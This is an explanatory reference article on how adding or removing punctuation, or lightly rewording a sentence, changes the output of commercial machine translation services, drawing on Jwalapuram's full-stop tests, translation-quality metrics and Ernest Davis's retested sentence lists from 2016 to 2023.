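# How small changes in wording and punctuation alter the output of commercial machine translation

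## How translation services work and what counts as a trivial change

Machine translation uses a computer program to translate text from one human language into another. Most people use it through a translation service, which a company offers to the public or to paying customers without releasing the model or its training data. Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Translator are among the best known. The user enters a text, called the source, and receives a translation, called the output.

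Adding a full stop to a sentence, or rewording it without changing its meaning, sometimes changes the meaning of the translation. A translation service can also translate the same sentence correctly one year and incorrectly the next, because the provider has replaced the underlying model.

Even a rare fault of this kind would affect many people. *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) reports that Google's translation tools have more than a billion users and translate around a trillion words a month. These are the company's own figures, given by one of its vice-presidents. The word count covers Translate, Google Search and two tools that translate whatever is on a phone's screen or in front of its camera. Much of this text is easy to translate (the most common phrase is "Thank you"). But suppose, for illustration, that sentences average ten words and that a stray punctuation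 mark changes the meaning of one sentence in a million. That would still be 100,000 sentences a month. DeepL, a German company, sells mainly to organisations. Fortune's *DeepL long a leader in translation tech finally embraces LLMs* (2024) gave its customer base as over 100,000 businesses, governments and other bodies.

### From source to output, one token at a time

Neural machine translation uses a neural network trained mainly on parallel text, meaning texts paired with their translations. A preliminary step splits the source text into tokens. Common words usually stay whole, and rarer ones are split into fragments. Google Research's *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (2016) listed this splitting among the field's remedies for rare words. A full stop normally becomes its own token, so "The tenant did not pay." might enter the network as six tokens, one for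 each word and one for the stop. Removing the stop, a change a human reader would hardly notice, would then remove a sixth of the network's input.

The network turns each token into a list of numbers, then adjusts each list based on the others. After a few rounds, the numbers for "pay" also reflect "not", "tenant" and, to some degree, the full stop. This mixing lets a system tell a river bank from a bank that lends money, but it also spreads every token's influence beyond its own place in the sentence.

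The output then appears piece by piece. At every step the network gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the source and the output so far. For a source x and an output y made of n tokens, the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The words a translation system has already written constrain the words it writes next. To produce the French sentence "Le locataire n'a pas payé" (the tenant did not pay), for example, it has to start the negation before the verb, with "n'". If it writes "Le locataire a" instead, the first half of the negation is missing and "payé" (paid) is a natural next word.

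Choosing the most likely token at each step does not always produce the most likely sentence. Suppose one opening token has a probability of 0.5 and its best continuation has 0.4, for a combined probability of 0.20. Another opening token has a probability of only 0.4, but its best continuation has 0.9, for a combined 0.36. A system that always chose the most likely next token would miss the second, more likely output. There are far too many possible outputs to score them all, so many systems use beam search, which keeps a handful of partial outputs, extends each of them and drops the lowest-scoring ones at each step.

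*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), the paper behind Google's first neural service, describes two corrections to the score. One adjusts for length, because each additional token multiplies the total by a number below one, so the uncorrected score would favour short outputs. The other is a coverage penalty, which favours outputs that are likely to account for all the words of the source. Neither checks whether the output means the same as the source. The score reflects what is probable given the training data, so when two candidates with opposite meanings score almost the same, adding or removing a full stop can change which one is chosen.

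A large language model also writes token by token, but it is trained to continue text of all kinds and translates when someone instructs it to. Google sells both this newer type and the older one to developers. In Google Cloud's guide *Translate text*, the sample request for Gemini, Google's family of large language models, puts the source text and the language labels into a single string, so the model could take the source as an instruction. The guide also explains "temperature", a setting for how much chance affects the choice of tokens. At zero the model always picks the most probable token, but according to the guide, a small amount of variation remains. The same source sent twice can therefore produce two different outputs, and anyone testing whether a comma changed a translation has to rule out this variation first.

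### What the services have run since 2006

When Google entered the field, most commercial systems used vocabularies and grammars that linguists had written by hand. On 28 April 2006, *Statistical machine translation live* (Och, 2006) announced an online statistical system for Arabic and English. The system learned to translate through statistical analysis of billions of words of text, some in the target language alone and some consisting of human translations aligned with their originals. An early version needed 40 hours and 1,000 machines to translate 1,000 sentences, but a year later the system could translate a sentence in under a second (Google, 2012). Google at first used technology from the firm Systran for its other languages. It later switched to its own statistical system for all 25 languages it then offered, as Search Engine Land reported in *Google Translate Drops Systran For Home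 Brewed Translation*.

A statistical system of this type translated a sentence in short phrases and then joined them. The neural system that replaced it processes the whole sentence at once. Google's *Found in translation* announced the switch, which Eadicicco (2016), in *Why Google’s Translation App Is About to Get Much Better*, dates to 15 November 2016. Google began with eight languages, each to and from English: French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish. These accounted for more than 35% of all queries, and Google planned to extend the method to all 103 languages it then covered.

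*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* reports that the neural system made an average of 60% fewer translation errors than the older system when people rated their output side by side. The figure is Google's own and comes from a test on isolated, simple sentences. Because it is an average, the new system could still get some sentences wrong that the older one got right.

The third change is still under way. In early November 2025, a switch between "Fast" and "Advanced" appeared in the Translate app for iPhones. Advanced used Gemini and worked only between English and French and between English and Spanish, according to Dataconomy's *Gemini now powers Google Translate Advanced mode* (2025). It was the default, as 9to5Google reported in *Google Translate adding model picker for ‘Advanced’ or ‘Fast’ translations*, so people who never opened the menu could be switched to Gemini without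 choosing it. On 12 December 2025, Google announced Gemini text translation between English and nearly 20 languages, available in the United States and India in the app and on the web (Yao, 2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*).

Elsewhere the older system remained longer. In mid-September 2026, *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* (石井, 2026), on the Japanese blog Jetstream, reported that the Android app in Japan now offered a choice between "Advanced" and "Classic", while the website and iPhone app did not. Google had not announced any expansion of the text feature beyond the first two countries. Speech translation uses separate models, which also change. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live And Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026) reported a new one in December 2026.

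Since late 2025, Google Translate has used more than one technology at a time. Two people who type the same sentence at the same time may reach different models, depending on the country, the language pair, the device and a menu setting. Paying customers can also choose between models. Google Cloud's *Google translation offerings* lists both the neural model and a "Translation LLM", and the company's guide for developers says the LLM is far more likely to rewrite a sentence substantially so that it sounds natural. Reports of tests on Google's translation should therefore give the date and, from now on, the model.

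DeepL has gone further and says its older "Classic" model is no longer available on any platform. The company had worked with neural networks since 2017, and in July 2024 it released its first model built on large language model technology, Fortune reported. DeepL now describes its system as its own large language model, specialised for translation.

A developer's program sends text to DeepL and may state a preference for quality or speed. DeepL's *Understanding model types* explains that the company hosts many models, adds new ones continuously and picks one for each request. According to DeepL's *FAQ Classic model sunset*, a program that stated no preference in the first quarter of 2026 got the Classic model, which was then more than two years old. From the third quarter, the same program would get the new model without any change to its code. Customers who asked for quality had upgrades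 in April 2025, November 2025 and March 2026, with another planned for June. DeepL's response to each request names the type of model used, but the type stayed the same through all of those upgrades.

Microsoft moved its Translator to neural networks in the same period as Google and DeepL.

### Which changes should matter

This section defines a few terms for studying these failures. The examples below are invented and show translations from English into French.

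- A *surface change* alters the form of the source and leaves its meaning as it was: "The tenant did not pay" gains a full stop.
- *Framing* is how a source puts the same content, through word order, quotation marks, an added clause or wording that resembles an instruction: "On Monday the tenant paid" instead of "The tenant paid on Monday".
- A *flip* is a change of meaning in the output that a surface change in the source has caused: with the full stop, "Le locataire n'a pas payé" turns into "Le locataire a payé", and the tenant has paid.
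- A *regression* is a sentence that an earlier version of a service translated correctly and a later version gets wrong: the negation is there in 2019 and gone in 2021.
- *Consistency* is how alike the outputs are for two versions of the same source: if both versions come out as "Le locataire a payé", consistency is perfect and both outputs are wrong.

Consistency is much easier to measure than correctness. If two source sentences have the same clear meaning but their translations differ in meaning, at least one translation must be wrong, and a tester can tell this without a correct translation for comparison. Agreement does not show that the translations are correct, because both may contain the same error.

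Many small changes should alter the output. Adding a question mark to "You signed the form" turns a statement into a question, and a Spanish translation should then have a question mark at each end. Commas can change the meaning even more. "The passengers who had tickets boarded" implies that some passengers had no tickets and did not board, while "The passengers, who had tickets, boarded" means that they all boarded. A system that ignored every comma would produce more stable output but would translate such sentences badly.

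Other changes may reasonably alter the style of the translation, but nothing else. Writing "don't" for "do not", or ending on an exclamation mark, makes the text a little less formal, and the translation may become less formal too. A German translation might even switch from "Sie", the formal word for "you", to "du", the familiar one. English does not mark that distinction, so neither version is a mistranslation, although a bank writing to its customers would care a good deal which one it got.

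Adding a full stop to the end of a complete statement, putting a second space between sentences, or replacing straight quotation marks with curly ones should not change the translation, except for the matching mark in the output.

It is not always clear whether a change is trivial. English headlines usually have no full stop, so "Minister resigns" looks like a headline and "Minister resigns." looks like a sentence. A French headline writer might well prefer a noun phrase, "Démission du ministre", for the first, and a system trained on newspapers could have good reason to treat the two differently. Both translations should still mean that the minister is resigning.

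Flips are harder to interpret when the source sentence is ambiguous. "The chicken is ready to eat" may describe a meal or a hungry bird. If adding or removing a full stop changes the translation from one reading to the other, that is a flip under the definition above, but neither translation is strictly an error. A flip is strong evidence of a fault only when the source has one sensible reading.

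### Why the user does not notice

People use a translation service because they don't know one of the two languages, so they can read only the source or only the output. Someone writing to a landlord in a language they cannot read may see that their own message is correct, but they cannot judge the translation. Someone reading a translated web page understands the translation but cannot check it against the original.

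Errors are harder to notice when the translation is fluent, as modern output often is. In *Found in translation*, Google promoted its neural system partly by saying that its sentences were closer to those of a human speaker with proper grammar. Readers can tell from broken grammar that something has gone wrong. But "Le locataire a payé" ("The tenant has paid") is flawless French, so a landlord who receives it has no reason to ask whether the tenant meant the opposite.

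An ordinary user is also unlikely to notice a flip, because it is a difference between two outputs and the user requests only one. Users have little reason to translate a sentence again without its full stop unless they already suspect a problem. Some do translate the output back into their own language as a check, which can expose a lost negation. But this second translation can introduce a new error that makes a good translation look bad, or restore by chance what the first one lost.

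## Controlled tests that add or remove one punctuation mark

In *Pulling Out All The Full Stops*, Jwalapuram (2023) sent the same sentences with and without their full stops to Google, DeepL and Microsoft, using their paid developer APIs, and compared the outputs. All the translations were from German, Japanese or Ukrainian into English and date from December 2022.

Most sentences in the public test sets that researchers use to compare translation systems end in a full stop, so Jwalapuram pooled several sets to get enough sentences with other endings, then sorted them all by their last character. The insertion tests used 748 German, 956 Japanese and 515 Ukrainian sentences with no final mark. The systems translated each sentence unchanged, then with a full stop, an exclamation mark or a question mark at the end, and once with a random character for comparison. The deletion tests removed the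 final mark from sentences that ended in one of those three marks. For comparison, they also removed the last character from sentences with no final mark.

Of these changes, only the full stop is strictly a surface change, since the other two marks may rightly alter the translation. Services often copy an added mark into their output, so before comparing the two outputs, Jwalapuram removed any final mark that appeared in only one of them.

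### Measuring how far two outputs differ

The comparison relies on chrF, a score that Maja Popović proposed in 2015 for comparing a machine's output with a human translation, known as the reference. As *Out of the BLEU* (2022) explains, the calculation ignores spaces and uses pieces of one to six characters. The pieces overlap, so "not" contains the two-character pieces "no" and "ot". Precision, written chrP, is the share of the output's pieces that also occur in the reference. Recall, written chrR, is the share of the reference's pieces that also occur in the output. After averaging each over the six lengths, the formula combines them:

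chrF = (1 + β²) × chrP × chrR / (β² × chrP + chrR)

β is usually 2, which makes recall twice as important as precision, according to *Anticipation-Free Training for Simultaneous Machine Translation* (2022). The score is multiplied by 100, so identical texts score 100.

To measure consistency, Jwalapuram put the output for the unaltered source in the place of the reference. Suppose that output is "The tenant did not pay" and the output for the altered source is "The tenant did pay". The second has 13 three-character pieces, and 11 of them occur in the first, which has 16. For that length, precision is 11/13 and recall is 11/16. Over all six lengths, precision averages 0.825 and recall 0.666, so the score is:

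5 × 0.825 × 0.666 / (4 × 0.825 + 0.666) = 0.69, or 69 out of 100

The study counts a pair of outputs as inconsistent when the score is below 75, so it would catch this lost negation. But if both outputs continue with "the rent on Monday", the extra matching characters raise the score to 83, and the pair passes as consistent although the meaning is just as wrong. The rule can also flag a harmless paraphrase as inconsistent because it shares little text with the original wording. Jwalapuram gives no reason for choosing 75.

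### How often the outputs differed

The table shows the percentage of sentences for which the two outputs scored below 75 against each other.

| Source language | Character | Google, added | DeepL, added | Microsoft, added | Google, deleted | DeepL, deleted | Microsoft, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Full stop | 0.0 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| German | Exclamation mark | 11.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 14.7 | 4.9 |
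| German | Question mark | 13.5 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 18.4 | 23.0 | 17.3 |
| German | Random or last character | 10.4 | 9.4 | 6.5 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Japanese | Full stop | 24.3 | 30.7 | 20.6 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 10.0 |
| Japanese | Exclamation mark | 24.2 | 33.4 | 19.2 | 26.1 | 31.4 | 26.6 |
| Japanese | Question mark | 28.0 | 35.8 | 25.4 | 34.9 | 29.6 | 19.4 |
| Japanese | Random or last character | 22.3 | 27.1 | 18.8 | 33.4 | 37.5 | 33.5 |
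| Ukrainian | Full stop | 0.8 | 12.6 | 10.3 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Ukrainian | Exclamation mark | 10.5 | 15.1 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 10.1 |
| Ukrainian | Question mark | 23.9 | 20.8 | 22.1 | 21.6 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| Ukrainian | Random or last character | 10.7 | 13.4 | 9.1 | 12.2 | 15.5 | 17.5 |

Adding a full stop to 748 German sentences produced no inconsistent pairs in Google's translations, while the same change affected 24.3% of the Japanese sentences, or about 232 out of 956. One possible explanation, which the study does not test, is that Google standardised the final "." before translating from German and Ukrainian but did not do the same for the Japanese full stop, which is a different character (。).

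Chance might explain the differences, since a service may return different translations of an identical sentence. Jwalapuram does not report translating the same unchanged sentence twice. But if Google's output had varied much by chance in December 2022, some of that variation should have appeared in the German sentences too. There is no similar evidence for DeepL or Microsoft.

Japanese fared worst at all three services. The amount of parallel text available can explain only part of this. German has far more than the other two languages, but Jwalapuram puts Japanese and Ukrainian in the same middle category, and the Ukrainian outputs were much steadier. Japanese often omits the subject of a sentence, so a service has to supply one in English, which may make the output more sensitive to small changes.

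In Japanese, an added full stop made outputs inconsistent slightly more often than an added random character did at every service. The random character reduced quality more, though. Jwalapuram measured quality with COMET, a neural network that predicts it from the source, the output and a human reference. The Japanese translations scored around 40, and the random character lowered their scores by between 7 and 12 points. The full stop did not lower the score at any service, and it raised Microsoft's by 1.9.

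Adding a full stop hardly affected average quality. Measured against human translations, the average chrF changed by at most 0.9 points for any service and language, and that largest change was an improvement, for DeepL on Ukrainian. A company that tracked only average scores would have missed that nearly a third of DeepL's Japanese outputs had changed noticeably. Question marks did more harm. Adding them to Ukrainian sentences lowered Google's average chrF by 2.1 points and its COMET score by 9.9.

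The figures for deleted exclamation marks are less reliable than the rest. Only 69 Ukrainian and 102 German sentences ended in an exclamation mark, so a single Ukrainian sentence changes the percentage by about 1.4 points.

### What changed in the translations

The clearest reversal of meaning in the study involves a Ukrainian proverb: the apple, as everyone knows, falls not far from the tree. The source sentence ended in three dots, and Google translated it correctly. Removing one dot changed the output to "As you know, the apple falls far from the apple tree," although the source still contained "недалеко" (not far) and the proverb has only one sensible reading. Leaving aside the final dots, the two outputs score 76 against each other by the formula above, so they would count as consistent despite their opposite meanings.

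In another Ukrainian example, DeepL's output without a full stop was "If you ever want to write to me again, I will be waiting". With a full stop, it was "If ever you do not want to write to me, I will be waiting". The Ukrainian source contains a negation, "не захочете" ("you will not want"), so the version with the full stop is closer to the literal meaning. The version without the full stop is more natural English but omits the negation. A reader who knows only English would probably assume that the full stop had added the negation.

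However, the version with the negation scored lower against the human translation, by 2.1 points on chrF and 23 on COMET. Jwalapuram does not print that human translation. The translator may have dropped the negation because the sentence makes more sense without it, since people usually promise to wait for someone who may want to write. The example shows that a full stop can add or remove a negation, but it is poor evidence that full stops make services invent negations.

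In other cases both translations are poor. DeepL translated a German headline about Lake Tahoe as "The clean Lake Tahoe polluted by the germ change". With a question mark added to the headline, it described the lake as "contaminated by gerrymandering", the practice of redrawing electoral districts to favour one party. The German word is "Keimwandel", literally "germ change", which is not a standard word and may be a slip for "Klimawandel", climate change. The question mark could justify translating the headline as a question, but not mentioning electoral districts. The system probably had no strongly preferred translation for the unfamiliar word, so a small change to the input was enough to produce a quite different one.

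Two pairs of translations with smaller differences narrowly met the study's threshold, so its percentages count them as consistent. When a German sentence about people with guns lost its full stop, Microsoft's output changed from "we all have firearms here" to "we have all the firearms here", and the pair scored 75.5. The German allows both readings, but the difference would matter to a listener. An exclamation mark changed another Microsoft output from Elon Musk "lets Tesla shares rise" to "makes Tesla shares rise", with a score of 76.9.

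In some inconsistent pairs, however, the change improves the translation. In one pair, which scores only 25.9, Microsoft mistranslated a Japanese question about how often to send messages on LINE, a messaging app, as a question about the best time to send them. Without the question mark, Microsoft correctly produced "How many times a day should I send LINE?"

The percentages in the table include paraphrases and corrected errors, and they miss reversals of meaning that change only a few characters, so they don't measure how often translations were wrong or had their meaning reversed. Jwalapuram also examined outputs by hand and found "a few severe errors" in which the meaning changed completely, but gives no count. How often a full stop reversed the meaning of a translation in December 2022 is unknown.

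### Full stops and headlines

Full stops mostly changed the style of the translation. The services tended to write longer, complete sentences when the source text had a full stop, and something closer to a headline when it didn't. Microsoft translated a Ukrainian sentence about a plumbing fault as "The problem is with the temperature of the water heater and bath." with the full stop, and as "Problem with water heater temperature and bath." without it. Adding a full stop to a Japanese text changed Google's translation from "give me some advice" to "Please give me some advice".

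Jwalapuram attributes this to the training data, from which the systems have apparently learnt to associate a missing full stop with news headlines. This remains an inference without access to the data, but the pattern appeared across the services. The behaviour is sometimes correct, because many of the test sentences without a final mark are headlines and should be translated as headlines.

Always adding the full stop before translating would normally give both versions of a sentence the same output, but not necessarily the better one. The human translator had rendered the plumbing sentence as a short note ("Water heater temp and bath issue."), and the machine translation of the version without a full stop scored 11.8 chrF points higher against it. The Ukrainian proverb was translated correctly only with all its dots. Because both adding and removing marks made some translations worse, Jwalapuram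 concludes that tidying the punctuation first may make translations more consistent but is unlikely to improve them.

The study covers only English output, which limits the kinds of error it could find. Japanese marks several levels of politeness in its grammar, so a full stop that adds "please" in English might change the tone of a whole Japanese sentence. Jwalapuram raises this possibility but does not test it. The results also describe the services as they were in December 2022, before Google and DeepL adopted large language models.

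### Quality scores that react to a full stop

Before testing the translation services, Jwalapuram tested the metrics used to score translations. Each test added one punctuation mark to a copy of a sentence, then scored the copy as if it were a translation and the original were the reference. Every word matches, so a good metric's score should hardly change.

BLEU, long the standard score in the field, counts the runs of words that an output shares with the reference. Adding a full stop to copies of English reference sentences lowered BLEU by 9.1 points out of 100 but chrF by only 0.4. ChrF gives most weight to recall, the share of the reference that appears in the output, and an added character leaves recall perfect. The study relies on chrF because of this stability.

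The drop in COMET scores depended on the mark, and in English it was 6.8 points for a full stop and 18.2 for a question mark. A punctuation change can lower the score more than a real mistake does. In one comparison, adding a full stop after "Deauthorize your e-book reader" lowered it by 1.9 points, while changing "lets" to "makes" in the sentence about Musk lowered it by 0.8. A year earlier, *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) had found that COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and mistranslated names in translation between German and English. A developer who chose between two systems by COMET alone might prefer one that copied the punctuation correctly but got a number wrong.

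The test sets make this worse, because a service that copied the punctuation of some source sentences would lose points. In the 2022 set for Japanese into English, up to 10% of source sentences ended in a different punctuation mark from their human translations. For Ukrainian, the share was up to 5%.

### Punctuation lost on the way from speech to text

When people dictate, a program has to use the words, and sometimes the pauses, to predict where the full stops go. A translation service then receives those full stops as if they were part of the text.

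In *Streaming Punctuation* (2023), Behre, Tan and colleagues at Microsoft compared two ways of punctuating speech transcripts before machine translation. Their older method cut the speech after half a second of silence and punctuated each piece separately, which put too many full stops in the transcripts of people who pause while thinking. The new method waits until it detects the start of another sentence. The researchers applied both methods to 100 English recordings from the European Parliament and translated the transcripts with Microsoft's commercial Translator. The new method raised BLEU by an average of 0.66 points over seven languages, with gains ranging from 0.1 for French to 1.4 for Greek.

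The average gains are small, but individual sentences can be badly damaged. In one transcript, the older method had written "I. Just have to share the view". The German output kept the stray "I." and then translated the sentence correctly, with "Ich" (I) as its subject. The French output continued with "Il suffit de partager" ("It is enough to share"), which no longer mentions the speaker.

Chongbang, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects for Nepali into English in *Mitigating Structural Noise in Low-Resource S2TT*. They trained an open translation model further on Nepali text and then removed all the punctuation from its test sentences. BLEU fell by 4.4 to 11.3 points, depending on the test set. They also had three speakers read 300 sentences aloud and ran the recordings through a speech recogniser that produces no punctuation. A program that restored the punctuation,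 mainly full stops, raised BLEU from 31.5 to 36.4.

BLEU falls when a source without a full stop produces an English output without one, even if every word is right. In Jwalapuram's test, deleting only the full stop from English sentences lowered BLEU by 3.8 points. This effect probably accounts for a good deal of the drop on Nepali, as the human ratings also suggest. Three of the researchers, who did not know which version they were judging, rated how well the translations kept the meaning at 3.58 out of 5 without restored punctuation and 3.67 with it. That improvement looks much smaller than the five-point difference in BLEU.

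### Missing commas in English–Marathi translation

*Assessing and Improving Punctuation Robustness in English-Marathi Machine Translation* (Shejole, Deoghare and Bhattacharyya, 2026) examines punctuation in the middle of sentences rather than at the end. Its test set, Viram, has 54 English sentences that lack a mark readers need, most often a comma. Each comes with a corrected version and a translation of the intended meaning into Marathi, an Indian language with more than 80 million speakers. Many of the sentences come from a guide to punctuation in technical writing. A typical one begins "As the machine develops the forms we use to record data". Readers may first think that the machine is developing forms, then realize from the rest of the sentence that a comma belongs after "develops".

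Removing the punctuation mark makes the source harder for people to interpret too, which a surface change does not. The test measures whether a system can recover the likely meaning from context, as a careful reader would.

The main system was IndicTrans2, an open translation model for Indian languages. It translated two test inputs correctly when their commas were in place, but made errors when the commas were missing. Its Marathi translation of "Police say suspect confessed lawyer denies claim" omitted the confession and said that, according to the police, the suspect's lawyer had denied the claim. The other input, an instruction to check a pressure gauge periodically and raise the pressure if it is too low, became an instruction to check, if the gauge is operable, in order to raise the pressure.

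Shejole and colleagues tried two remedies: restoring the punctuation with a separate program before translation, and training IndicTrans2 further on sentences without punctuation. The table gives some of their results. ChrF++ is a version of chrF that also counts whole words.

| System and input | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicTrans2, marks missing | 21.72 | 59.45 | 0.739 |
| IndicTrans2, marks correct | 26.20 | 61.15 | 0.761 |
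| IndicTrans2, marks restored by the best program (by BLEU) | 25.12 | 60.56 | 0.760 |
| IndicTrans2, trained further without punctuation | 24.66 | 60.30 | 0.742 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, marks missing | 23.41 | 58.48 | 0.759 |
| GPT-5-mini, marks missing | 18.69 | 52.50 | 0.742 |

Both remedies recovered more than half of the BLEU points lost to the missing marks. With only 54 sentences in the test, a difference of about a point between two methods may be chance. On one general test set of ordinary text, either remedy lowered BLEU from 21.0 to about 17. Further training on normally punctuated sentences caused almost the same drop, so the retrained models may have scored lower because of the new training data rather than the missing punctuation.

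The last two rows concern large language models. The figures only partly support Shejole and colleagues' description of these models as less robust than the specialised remedies. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed the untreated IndicTrans2 on BLEU and COMET without special training for the task. The researchers also gave three smaller language models the corrected sentences, which raised their BLEU scores by between 1.5 and 4.8 points over direct translation of the faulty ones. All three were poor at Marathi, and none scored above 14 even with every comma in place. The study reports no scores on corrected sentences for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, so they may trail the best remedies because of weaker Marathi rather than missing commas.

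## One set of sentences retested from 2016 to 2023

Jwalapuram's tests show how punctuation affected three services' translations in a single month. Finding out whether a sentence translated correctly today will still be translated correctly in three years requires retesting it. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, retested the same sentences for more than six years. *Google Translate fails on simple sentences* (Davis, 2016) lists easy sentences that Google mistranslated in autumn 2016, with the date of each attempt. Davis returned to the list at intervals and had published twelve dated versions by March 2023.

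Most of the sentences are translated between English and French, and some involve German, Spanish or Italian. Davis ran them through Google, Systran and Microsoft's Bing translator, later added DeepL, and in 2023 tried two chatbots.

Davis warns in every version against treating the list as a serious benchmark. It is small, and he picked sentences that a service had failed on. In April 2022, for example, he included a sentence if DeepL got it wrong, if at least two of the other services did, or if it was particularly simple and any service failed on it. Counting failures on such a list doesn't show how often the services fail on ordinary text.

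Davis does not speak French, and he thanks a colleague for correcting some of his entries. A few errors remain. For example, in December 2019 he listed DeepL as both wrong and right on "The dog is pregnant".

### Pairs of sentences tried on the same date

Davis often made a small change to a sentence to see how it affected the translation. Both outputs in each row below come from the same version of his list.

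| Date | Service | Source and output | Altered source and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2016 | Google, into French | "Can you close the door, darling?" gives the formal "pouvez vous" | "Darling" at the front gives the familiar "peux-tu" (correct) |
| Aug 2018 | Google, into French | "The electrician whom we called to fix the telephone works on Sundays" gives "fonctionne" (functions) | Commas around the clause give a correct translation |
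| Aug 2018 | Google, into French | "Pierre chatted with his neighbor and sent regards to her father" gives "voisine", a female neighbour (correct) | "and he sent" gives "voisin", a male neighbour |
| Aug 2018 | DeepL, into French | The same sentence gives "voisin" | "and he sent" gives "voisine" (correct) |
| June 2019 | Google, into English | "Überstehen ist alles" gives "Survive is everything" | Quotation marks around it give "Survive everything" |
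| Dec 2019 | DeepL, into French | "The clock that we gave to the electrician works" comes out correctly | "the busy German electrician" gives an error |
| Mar 2023 | Google, into French | "The mechanic we called to fix the clocks has stopped working" comes out correctly | "The mechanics" and "have" give an error |
| Mar 2023 | Google, Bing and ChatGPT, into French | "The doctor and her sister shouted to Jacques, but they weren't loud enough" gives "ils", the masculine "they" | "The secretary and her sister" gives "elles", the feminine (correct) |

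Adding quotation marks is the purest surface change in the table. The German line is a simplified quotation from the poet Rilke and means "Surviving is everything". Davis observed in June 2019 that Google's first translation was bad English but still recognisable. With quotation marks added, the translation became an order to survive everything.

Moving "darling" changes only the framing. In French, a speaker who calls someone "chéri" would hardly address them as "vous", so Google failed to use a clue that it had used when the word came first. Davis also recorded that month that when an English sentence ended with a full stop and then a closing quotation mark, Google's French left out the closing mark. When the two marks were swapped, the French punctuation was correct. His altered sentence also lacks a comma after "said", so the order of the marks may not be the only cause.

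The commas in the electrician sentence change its meaning slightly. Without them, the clause identifies one electrician among several, while with them it adds a detail about an electrician the reader already knows. But under both readings a person is doing a job, and French uses "travailler" for this and "fonctionner" for machines. In August 2018, Davis found the same Google error in German and Spanish. It did not appear in Italian until he changed "works" to "does not work".

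Adding "he" before "sent" had opposite effects on Google and DeepL. The neighbour must be a woman, because Pierre sends regards to "her" father. Google translated "neighbour" as feminine only without "he", and DeepL only with it. (DeepL's "correct" output, as printed, pairs the feminine noun with a masculine "son", but Davis's own model answer has the same mistake, so he may have miscopied DeepL's output.) Advising users to include or omit "he" in such a sentence would therefore have helped with only one of the services.

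Extra words between a noun and its verb also caused errors. In late 2020, DeepL correctly translated into French, Spanish, Italian and German a sentence about a mechanic who came to fix a clock and no longer works. When Davis changed the clock to a washing machine "that is in my basement", DeepL got the sentence wrong in all four languages.

The last two rows of the table are not flips as this reference defines them, because changing the number of mechanics or swapping "doctor" and "secretary" changes the meaning. The errors still fall on words that the change should not have affected. "Stop working" has the same sense for one mechanic as for several. On the natural reading, "her sister" makes the doctor or secretary a woman, so French needs "elles" in both sentences. Davis saw gender bias here, which seems right. DeepL and Systran wrongly used "ils" for both the doctor and the secretary.

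### The electrician sentence and its full stop

Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the electrician sentence in their book *Rebooting AI*, in a chapter where they argue that computers cannot yet read with understanding. Marcus and Davis (2019) explain in a footnote to *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* that Google's translation was wrong when they wrote the passage in August 2018. By the time they edited the draft in March 2019, Google got it right. But the error came back if they left off the full stop, put the sentence in parentheses, or changed the electrician to an engineer.

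Here one missing full stop changed the meaning of a verb. Jwalapuram's near-zero figures for Google and German full stops are compatible with this, because they come from tests of translation into English more than three years later.

Marcus and Davis conclude that nobody can easily guarantee that a given sentence will work from one day to the next, and suggest that changes in the training data are perhaps responsible. But two checks seven months apart cannot show daily variation, and Davis's list contains some evidence against it. On 25 August 2017 he rechecked the 21 sentences he had put to Google in May and June of that year, and 20 of the translations were the same as before, so Google's output could evidently remain stable for two or three months at a time.

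They claim more broadly that the system does not analyze how the parts of a sentence fit together. A person connects "works" with "electrician" across the intervening clause, whereas the network, they argue, relies on which words tend to occur together. They write that "even skeptics like us are amazed" by the results, and grant that this approach suits translation unusually well because parallel text is plentiful and most words have a rough counterpart in the other language.

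The result with the missing full stop only partly supports the claim. A weak preference for the right verb would produce the same pattern as a complete failure to connect the verb with its subject, and the outputs alone are not enough to distinguish them.

### Sentences that went from right to wrong

The table below shows regressions found by comparing the versions of the list. "Dropped" means that Davis removed or replaced the sentence. One version is dated December 2020 but includes results up to July 2021, so the table dates it 2020–21.

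| Source | Service | Right | Later wrong | After that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The telephone is working" | Google, into German | June 2015 | Sept 2016 | Right in Dec 2016 |
| "The telephone in Maria's bedroom is working" | Google, into French | Dec 2016 | May 2017 | Dropped |
| "The electrician who is talking on the telephone is working" | Microsoft, into French | Nov 2016 | Dec 2016 | Dropped |
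| "My neighbor is a woman" | Google, into French | Aug 2018 | June 2019 to May 2020 | Right from 2020–21 |
| "My neighbor is a woman" | DeepL, into French | 2017 to June 2019 | Dec 2019 to Mar 2023 | No later check |
| "My neighbor is a woman" | Bing, into French | 2017 | Aug 2018, June 2019 | Right in Dec 2019, wrong in May 2020, right from 2020–21 |
| "Je découpe un avocat pour le déjeuner" | DeepL, into English | 2017 | Aug 2018, June 2019 | Right in Dec 2019 |
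| "Pierre chatted with his neighbor and sent regards to her father" | Google, into French | Aug 2018 | June 2019 to May 2020 | Dropped |
| "The plumber who we called to fix the dishwasher doesn't work any longer" | DeepL, into French | Dec 2019 | May 2020 | Dropped |
| "Pierre's parents miss him" | Bing, into French | Dec 2019 | May 2020 | Right from 2020–21 |
| "The dog that I gave to my sister is pregnant" | Google and Bing, into French | 2020–21 | Apr 2022 | Dropped |
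| "J'ai acheté des fleurs à Mary…" | Bing, into English | Apr 2022 | Mar 2023 | No later check |

The table leaves out the March 2019 version, in which Davis mostly repeated the results from August 2018. He still listed Google's translation of the electrician sentence as wrong, although according to the footnote in *Rebooting AI*, Google translated it correctly that month.

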